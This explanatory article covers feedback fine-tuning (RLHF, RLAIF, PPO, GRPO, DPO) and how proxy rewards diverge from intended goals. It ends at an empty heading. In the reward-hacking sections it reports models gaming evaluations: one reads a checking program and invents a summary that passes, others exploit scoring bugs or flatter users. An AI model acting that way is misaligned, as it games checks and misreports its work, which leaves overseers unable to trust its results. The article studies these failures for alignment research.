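# Fine-tuning language models with human and AI feedback for specialised tasks, and whether they learn the intended goal

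## How human and AI judgments become a training signal

Feedback fine-tuning adapts a language model, a program that generates text one fragment at a time, using judgments about its answers. People supply the judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and another language model supplies them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Developers use these methods where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, which is usual in medicine, law, teaching and advertising, and common in programming. The intended objective is what the designer wants from the model, whether or not anyone can write it down. A training algorithm can only raise a number, so it raises a proxy reward that stands in for the objective. How well feedback training works depends largely on where this reward comes from.

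### Judging what nobody can define

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model, called the policy, gives each possible action or answer a probability. It produces one, a reward function scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Unlike games, most tasks have no built-in score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what reward function would suit a household robot, or a car in busy city traffic. Training a model to copy human demonstrations avoids the need for a reward function, but the model struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

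People can, however, recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on this ability. In its best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A separate neural network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, using backward rotation, height and some velocity terms. The robot trained with this formula also did backflips, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes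 the result as "a lot less elegant".

The researchers' benchmark tests are firmer evidence than the backflip, which is an anecdote and relied on feedback from the researchers themselves. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, and human judgments did only slightly worse than error-free simulated ones. The method did less well on Atari games. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

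Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robotics tasks, a reward network that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, but on Atari neither was consistently better. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert says a core intuition of the method is that people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

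### From demonstrations to a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Working at OpenAI, they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from GPT-3, which had been trained to predict the next word of internet text. A base model like this continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. In his RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert describes prompting a later base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about a law on internet gambling, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

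The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, corrects this. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and developers trained GPT-3 on these as before, by predicting the next word. The resulting model becomes the starting point for the policy. A frozen copy of it becomes the reference model, which developers use to measure how far the policy has moved.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-generated answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, though, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

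A reward model is a language model whose output layer gives a single number in place of the next word. To get from "this answer beat that one" to a number, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every answer A a hidden score r(A) and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

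If the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum gives 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the second.

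Only the gap between scores matters in this formula. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself and does not indicate a correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The comparisons are also relative. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

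The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. If half the raters want a short answer and the other half a thorough one, the fitted scores come out equal, just as they would if nobody saw any difference between the answers. Such disagreement is common. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted choices with 72% accuracy for contractors whose data they had trained on, and 70% for other contractors. The reward model therefore predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have, but the score that the next stage of training maximises still contains a good deal of noise.

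Developers also have to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered them only at the start. The reward network then captured only part of the task, and in the table-tennis game Pong this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. Language model developers therefore prefer comparisons between answers from the current model or a close relative of it, which they call on-policy data. Collecting this data is expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches.

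### What the policy maximises

The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy answers new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. If the reward were the only consideration, the policy could drift toward any text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

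maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for each answer divided by the reference model's probability. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The penalty limits the policy's drift from the reference model, but it cannot guarantee that the proxy reward stays trustworthy.

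This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer

reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt allows just two answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer keeps its weight of 0.7, because exp(0) is 1, while the second gets 0.3 × exp(2), or about 2.22. Dividing these weights by their sum, 2.92, gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.24 and 0.76. This policy favours the second answer but still sometimes gives the first. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty is 0.54. A policy that always gave the second answer would get the full reward of 1, but the penalty would reduce its score to 0.40. The unchanged reference model would score 0.30.

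The result depends heavily on β. At β = 2 the second answer's probability rises only to 0.41, while at β = 0.1 it rises almost to 1. A small β can also make a rare answer dominate. If the reference model produces some answer once in a thousand tries, and that answer earns 1 while all others earn 0, then at β = 0.1 the ideal policy gives it 96% of the time. This is useful if the rare answer is excellent, but if the reward model has scored it highly by mistake, nearly every reply will now contain the error. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so in this idealised picture feedback training only redistributes probability among answers the model could already produce.

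### PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation

Nobody can apply the solution directly, because computing Z would require summing over every text the model might write. Practical algorithms either approach the solution in small steps or avoid computing Z.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates a model in small steps. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it for simulated robots and video games, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT. A separate network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect. An answer's advantage is its actual reward minus that estimate. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, but it clips the incentive to do so. With the usual setting of 0.2, raising an answer's probability by more than a fifth in one round does not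 improve the training objective any further. Without a limit of this kind, repeated updates on the same batch can wreck the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no limit averaged −0.39. InstructGPT's training needed both clipping and the KL penalty, because clipping compares the policy with itself at the start of the round, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of the original next-word training, because PPO alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

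The value model is typically as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value model. Instead, the policy answers the same question many times (64 in that paper), and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the good answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the rest −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that question. With GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its individual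 answers and its majority answer over several attempts were right more often, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was right did not improve. That fits the idea of redistribution, though a result from one small model may not carry over to the far longer runs of 2026. DeepSeek later used GRPO for a much larger model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and contains the hard-to-compute Z. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels. In the two-answer case, 0.5 × log(0.76/0.3) is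 0.46 for the second answer, and 0.5 × log(0.24/0.7) is −0.54 for the first. The gap is 1, the same as between the original rewards. DPO therefore puts these log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the scores and fits the policy directly to the raters' choices. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left that weighting out, the model could degenerate.

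In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. DPO is simpler, but it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer it begins to produce. DPO also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption as much as the older pipeline does, because the policy itself serves as the reward model.

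### Replacing the human rater

A language model can also make the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used one for some of the comparisons. They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests but remain useful, and they tried to train it without any human labels for harmfulness. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution". Under one of them, the model has to pick the less harmful response, favouring what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

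The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, an instruction-following model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then had the same model criticise its reply using a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it. They did this four times, drawing a new principle each time, then trained a base model on the rewritten replies and ordinary helpful ones.

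The new model then produced two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model received both as a multiple-choice question along with one of the principles. The researchers used the probability that the feedback model gave each option as the training target, so an option given 0.8 had a target of 0.8 rather than 1. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers also let the feedback model reason in writing before it answered. This improved its judgment but pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1 every time, so they restricted them to between 40% and 60%. The rest of the pipeline was ordinary RLHF. The researchers fitted a reward model to 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained the policy against it.

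Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison slightly favoured the new assistant, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that explained their objections over replies that dodged. The older assistant's human labels were collected without that instruction and had probably rewarded dodging. The experiment shows that AI labels can work as a training signal, but it is weaker evidence that they are better than human labels that follow the same instructions.

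People still supplied the helpfulness labels and wrote the principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. But human judgment enters at a different point. In RLHF it is spread over tens of thousands of individual choices that no one can read as a whole. In Constitutional AI a few sentences that anyone can inspect state the goal, and the feedback model judges every case by its interpretation of them. That interpretation is harder to inspect, and if it has a consistent bias, collecting more labels from the same model will not average it out.

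### Rewards from a program, and current practice

For some tasks, an ordinary program can judge the answers. It can compare the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run unit tests, which are short routines that call a piece of code and check the result. Lambert and colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in their 2024 work on the Tülu 3 models, and DeepSeek's R1 popularised it. The policy still trains with an algorithm such as GRPO, but without raters or a reward model. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a pass means the same thing throughout training, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those used to fit the reward model.

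A program can only check what someone has expressed in code. A unit test cannot detect whether code is readable or whether it fails on an input the test's author never considered, and no test exists for tactful medical advice. The reward is therefore still a proxy, though with a different kind of error. Programmatic checks can also be combined with reward models and preference data. *DeepSeekMath* used a correctness rule to label answers, then trained a reward model on those labels. Lambert describes preference pairs that need no rater, such as two poems about a goldfish where only one follows the instruction to start each sentence with the letter g.

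The InstructGPT recipe of 2022 is now one part of a longer process. The 2026 text of the RLHF Book divides the training that follows the base model into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning by RLHF and related methods, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Preference fine-tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance in fields like mathematics and code. For open-ended tasks that no program can check, developers may also have a language model, called an AI judge, score each answer against a list of weighted criteria. DPO made preference training practical for groups that had struggled to reproduce the full pipeline. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that variations on DPO were the exciting research topic of 2024, before reinforcement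 learning methods took over that role in 2025.

According to the RLHF Book, R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to train its base model. As of 2026, a single experiment on how such training scales can use 10,000 to 100,000 hours. AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, and many teams new to RLHF skip human data entirely, but according to Lambert, the proportions of human and AI feedback behind the latest models are unknown.

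## The intended goal, the stated goal and the reward

The reward that feedback training raises only stands in for what the designer wants, such as a sound diagnosis or an advertisement that sells. To find out where the two part ways, it helps to separate four things. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one:

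- Intended objective: what the designer wants. Here, it was the red block sitting on top of the blue one.
- Stated objective: the measure, instruction or list of criteria that the designer writes down to stand for the intended objective. Here, the bottom face of the red block should be high off the floor.
- Proxy reward: the number that training raises. Here, it was the height of that face while the arm was not touching the block.
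- Learned behaviour: what the policy does after training. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without any stacking.

A program can measure a block's height exactly, so the stated objective and the proxy reward are almost the same in this case. They differ more under human feedback, where the stated objective is the instructions that raters receive and the proxy reward is the score from a reward model fitted to their choices. An earlier DeepMind scheme, summarised by Analytics India Magazine, had three levels: the designer's wishes, the blueprint for building the system, and the system's behaviour. For feedback training, the blueprint needs to be split into the stated objective and the proxy reward, because good instructions can still lead to bad scores.

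Intent can get lost in writing down the goal, scoring answers against it, or learning from the scores. The Lego experiment went wrong at the first step. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to forget. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the boat to finish quickly, but to make learning easier they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

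Even when the stated goal is right, scoring can fail in either the feedback or the reward model. The raters may misjudge an answer, or the reward model may score new answers wrongly even if the raters made no mistakes. The first kind of failure occurred in OpenAI's early experiments with human comparisons, where raters watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen.

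At the learning step, the policy may fail to find the behaviour that scores best. It may also behave as intended in training but pursue a different goal in new situations, even though the reward was correct. This second failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Better learning does not make up for faults in the other two steps. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, while a weaker one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted.

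### Reward hacking, specification gaming, sycophancy and incompetence

Researchers use the names for these failures loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists specification gaming and even goal misgeneralisation as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) counts sycophancy as one of six kinds of reward hacking. It is still useful to distinguish the failures because they need different fixes. For example, more training may fix incompetence but is likely to make reward hacking worse.

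Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, the intended objective. The flipped Lego block is an example of both. The robot hand earned a high reward without grasping the object, which was the stated objective, so on a strict reading it is reward hacking but not specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues still include it because they use "specification" broadly enough to cover the reward and the training environment. They also include a simulated robot that was meant to walk but exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat gaming a training signal and breaking the intended limits of an environment as separate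 categories in *AI Finds A Way*, their collection of 26 anecdotes, though they say the categories overlap somewhat.

Specification gaming can also happen outside training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of tasks in text files, one of which was empty when it should have contained an article to summarise. The prompt explained that a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article was missing, read the checking program, and made up a summary that passed. The researchers note that some people use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation. The made-up summary counts as reward hacking only under the second, broader definition.

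A surprising solution is not always a failure. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that broke the conventions of expert play and helped it win the game. The designers wanted AlphaGo to win by any legal move, so the stated objective matched the intended one. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The difference depends on what the designer wanted, which is not part of the reward.

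Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It is defined by the content of an answer, whereas reward hacking depends on how the answer relates to a reward. The two overlap when raters prefer answers that agree with them and training strengthens the habit. But Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that models also show sycophancy before any feedback training. A base model can therefore be sycophantic without having a feedback reward to hack. Casper and colleagues add that RLHF can amplify the tendency, though in 2023 it was unclear how much of it RLHF caused.

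Ignorance can look like sycophancy too. If a user gives a wrong date for a treaty and the model agrees, the model may be deferring or may not know the date. Asking the same question without the user's opinion helps to show which. How much sycophancy is found also depends on how it is defined. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares two definitions in one test environment. The broad one covers any sycophancy for reasons other than truthfulness. The narrow one requires the model to sort users by how trusting they are and treat them differently. Models trained by reinforcement learning rarely mentioned the narrow strategy in their written reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning looks much less effective under the narrow definition.

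A model's failure is due to incompetence when the model would score higher if it could do the task. The evaluation group METR relied on this contrast between incompetence and reward hacking when it found models exploiting bugs in its scoring code. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Such evidence is not always available. Suppose a model gives a wrong dosage because it has not learned the right one, and a rater who is also unaware of the right dosage approves the answer. The error began as incompetence, but training makes it more likely. If the model keeps giving that dosage because it scores well, this is reward hacking, even though the model never deliberately cheated.

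When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models in the missing-article test to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok, where it fell to 7%. The models could evidently tell that the article was missing, so inability does not explain the inventions. The result is also consistent with a more charitable explanation, that some models took the original prompt to require an answer to every task.

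A model can also have a tendency to cheat but lack the ability to act on it. In four pairs of openly available models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. But before this training, some of the models struggled to make progress in the more complicated environments, so they may not have reached the loopholes. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

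Because the failures differ so much, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against pooling them into one rate of reward hacking. For example, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gamed its tasks 56% more often than DeepSeek-V3, the model it came from. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test of software tool use in which V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, in 13.9%, about 23 times as often. Both figures are valid, but they measure different opportunities to cheat.

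### When a proxy is hackable

A designer would like to know in advance whether a proxy is safe to raise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a mathematical question. They assume that the intended objective has a true reward, even if nobody can compute it, and compare policies by their expected reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

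proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

Changing from A to B then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. Each room has a value, and the reward is the sum of the values of the cleaned rooms. The table gives the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

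| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No set of rooms scores higher on the proxy and is worth less |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic (worth 1) over the bedroom and kitchen (worth 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | The attic and bedroom (2.5) are worth more than the kitchen (2), as the proxy implies |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic and bedroom (2.5) over the kitchen (3) |

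A proxy can therefore leave things out and stay safe, as long as the omissions combined matter less than any single thing it includes. The last two rows differ only in the value of the kitchen, and a designer who cannot put exact numbers on the true reward would not know which row applies.

Even these safe cases depend on the robot choosing a fixed set of rooms. A stochastic policy chooses partly at random, as a language model does when it samples an answer. Skalse and colleagues proved that only trivial pairs of rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies. A pair is trivial if one reward is constant, giving every policy the same value, or if both rewards rank all policies in exactly the same order. Neither case allows a useful simplification, because a constant proxy gives the model nothing to learn from and a proxy with the same ranking as the true reward already captures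 the designer's preferences in full.

The first row of the table shows why randomness matters. Suppose one robot cleans the whole house on 5 days out of 12, chosen at random, and does nothing on the others. Its average proxy reward is 0.83 and its average true reward is 1.25. Another robot cleans just the attic every day and earns 1 on both rewards. Replacing the first robot with the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so a proxy that was safe when robots made fixed choices becomes hackable when they can choose at random.

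The same construction works in general. Mixing the best policy with the worst gives a policy at every level of reward between them. Cleaning the attic is halfway up the proxy's scale, at 1 out of 2, but only a third of the way up the true scale, at 1 out of 3. A mixture with a 5/12 share of the best policy falls between those two points, so it beats the attic policy on the true reward and loses to it on the proxy. Such a mixture exists whenever a policy has different positions on the two scales, so the proxy is unhackable only if every policy has the same position on both. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can depend on past events, and a geometrical one for policies that depend only on the current situation. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not avoid the problem. But if the list of policies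 is finite, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem shows only that hacking is possible. A proxy is hackable if there is any pair of possible policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. The definition also treats worrying and harmless pairs alike. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change instead would have a low proxy reward and an enormous true one, which is enough to make the proxy hackable, but the robot will not learn that policy. Real training starts from one reference model and moves in small steps, often with a penalty for moving far from it.

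Experiments are needed to establish how often training actually finds a harmful change. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also wrote that, in practice, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. They advise treating a learned reward as a means of producing a policy, and testing that policy before deployment, because the reward itself almost certainly cannot be proved safe.

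Researchers need a threshold for saying that reward hacking has happened. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets one by comparing the trained policy with a base policy, which in feedback training would naturally be the reference model. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, so that it was a reasonable target to begin with. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The 2024 definition does not cover a model that exploits some flaws but still improves on its starting point, and applying it requires some way to measure the true reward.

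### AdLlama: clicks in place of sales

Meta's AdLlama is a commercial product in which all four levels are visible. Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that suggests variations of their ad text for them to choose from. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write variations that attract more clicks.

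The intended goal is usually sales, while the stated goal is more clicks per view. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, stands in for the true goal, the share that lead to a purchase or similar result. Clicks measure that goal less accurately, but purchases are so rare that their rate is too noisy to train on.

The proxy reward is another step away from the intended goal, because a newly written ad has no clicks yet and Jiang and colleagues needed a reward model to predict how it would do. They used past campaigns in which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience, so they could attribute differences in clicks to the text. This gave about 7 million pairs of texts, and they treated the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as preferred. They fitted the reward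 model to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. A model that predicted click-through rates directly was worse at ordering similar texts.

On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the better ad about 57% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum for reward models at 60% to 75%. The low figure is partly due to noise in the clicks. Each text had at least 2,000 views, and at a click-through rate of 3% that means about 60 clicks, give or take 8 by chance. A text that is really 7% better would gain only 4 extra clicks, so at 2,000 views the worse text often gets more clicks. The reward model may therefore pick the text that is really better somewhat more than 57% of the time, but its score is still a weak guide to any single ad.

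Jiang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, and it tended to write ads that were too long. Besides the usual KL penalty, they subtracted a penalty proportional to length. Brevity became part of the stated objective only after this problem appeared. After enough training steps, the ads also became irrelevant or repetitive while the score kept rising, so the researchers used a second reward model and a small set of human judgments to choose an earlier version of the model.

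A randomised trial then tested AdLlama for 10 weeks from February 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained only to imitate example ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), rising from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views. It is fairly certain that AdLlama increased the rate, since several other statistical models gave similar results, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The reported standard error implies a 95% range from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), but about the same number of ads.

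Jiang and colleagues take the extra variations as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But the variations also complicate the main result. Meta's delivery system favours the texts that perform best, so some of the gain in clicks may come from having more texts to choose from rather than from each text being better. This difference matters for judging the reward model, though not to an advertiser who only wants clicks.

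The trial measured clicks, views, ads and variations, but not sales, and nobody checked whether the ads were true. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That holds only if the additional clicks are worth about as much as the old ones. Sales per view equal the click-through rate multiplied by the share of clicks that end in a sale, so a fall of just over 6% in that share would cancel the gain. The share could fall if the new texts attracted curious people who had no intention of buying, or if they promised more than the product offered, as happened when researchers trained models on simulated sales. Advertisers have to approve each text before it runs, which may catch some false claims, but they have little reason to remove exaggerations they profit from.

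The trial is therefore good evidence about scoring and learning. A reward model that was right only 57% of the time, with a length penalty and a carefully chosen stopping point, was enough to raise the real click-through rate. But the trial provides no evidence about the step from sales to clicks. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, AdLlama would be a case of reward hacking if it produced fewer sales than the imitation model, and a success if it produced more. The published results don't show which happened. Meta could find out by counting purchases over a whole trial, even if purchases are too rare to train on, and by having people compare a sample of the ads with the products they describe.

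## Overoptimisation: when the score rises and quality falls

Late in training, AdLlama's ads got worse even though their score kept rising. This is overoptimisation, which means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop improving the answers. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that a harmful change of policy exists for almost every proxy, but not that training will lead to it. Another argument is meant to show that it usually will. This argument is a version of Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

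### The argument, with three possible answers

The argument has three premises:

1. The proxy reward is wrong about some answers.
2. Training moves probability towards answers with high proxy rewards.
3. Overrated answers are more common among the highest-scoring answers than among answers in general.

If all this is true, training increasingly selects the proxy's mistakes, and quality eventually stalls or falls.

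Suppose a prompt allows three answers. A plain answer has a true value of 0.5 and a good answer has a true value of 1. The proxy scores both correctly. The third answer is padded and false, with a true value of 0, but the proxy scores it 2. The table shows how the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective changes as the KL weight β falls.

| KL weight β | Plain | Good | Padded but false | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
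|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the reference model) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.50 | 0.42 |

Weakening the penalty by lowering β helps at first, because the good answer gains more probability than the false one. The true value peaks near β = 0.66. Below about β = 0.39 the trained policy is worse than the reference model, and as β approaches zero the policy gives only the false answer. The proxy reward rises throughout. Even near the peak, at β = 0.7, the false answer is almost six times as common as it was before training, which the average true value doesn't show. For clinical advice, that increase might outweigh the improvement in the average.

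A proxy's mistake is dangerous only if it puts a bad answer above the good ones. If the proxy scored the false answer 0.9, which is still far too high, the good answer would have the top score. The true value would then be 0.90 at β = 0.25 and would approach 1 as β fell further. The argument therefore requires an overrated answer near the top of the scale. A learned reward model is likely to have one, given how many texts a policy could write, but this is less likely for a program that compares a final number with the known solution.

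Under the formula for the ideal policy, lowering β always raises the expected proxy reward, unless every answer has the same score. The expected true value rises only while it is positively correlated with the proxy among the answers the policy currently gives. In the example, this correlation is 0.72 in the reference model and −0.87 at β = 0.25. The correlation that *Correlated Proxies* requires under the base policy may therefore no longer hold after training. However, real training only approximates the ideal policy, and a short run may never sample a very rare answer.

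Errors can be over-represented among high scores even when the proxy is unbiased. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. If the true value and the noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, with the other point due to noise. A higher score still predicts a better answer, so this kind of noise makes progress smaller than it looks but never reverses it.

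Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse at higher scores. Answer length is a likely example. If longer answers tend to be better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy can then write answers much longer than any the raters saw, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues call this failure on answers unlike those in the training data "extremal" Goodhart, and the effect of noise "regressional" Goodhart. They expect the extremal kind to cause most of the decline in their experiments.

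### Measuring the rise and fall

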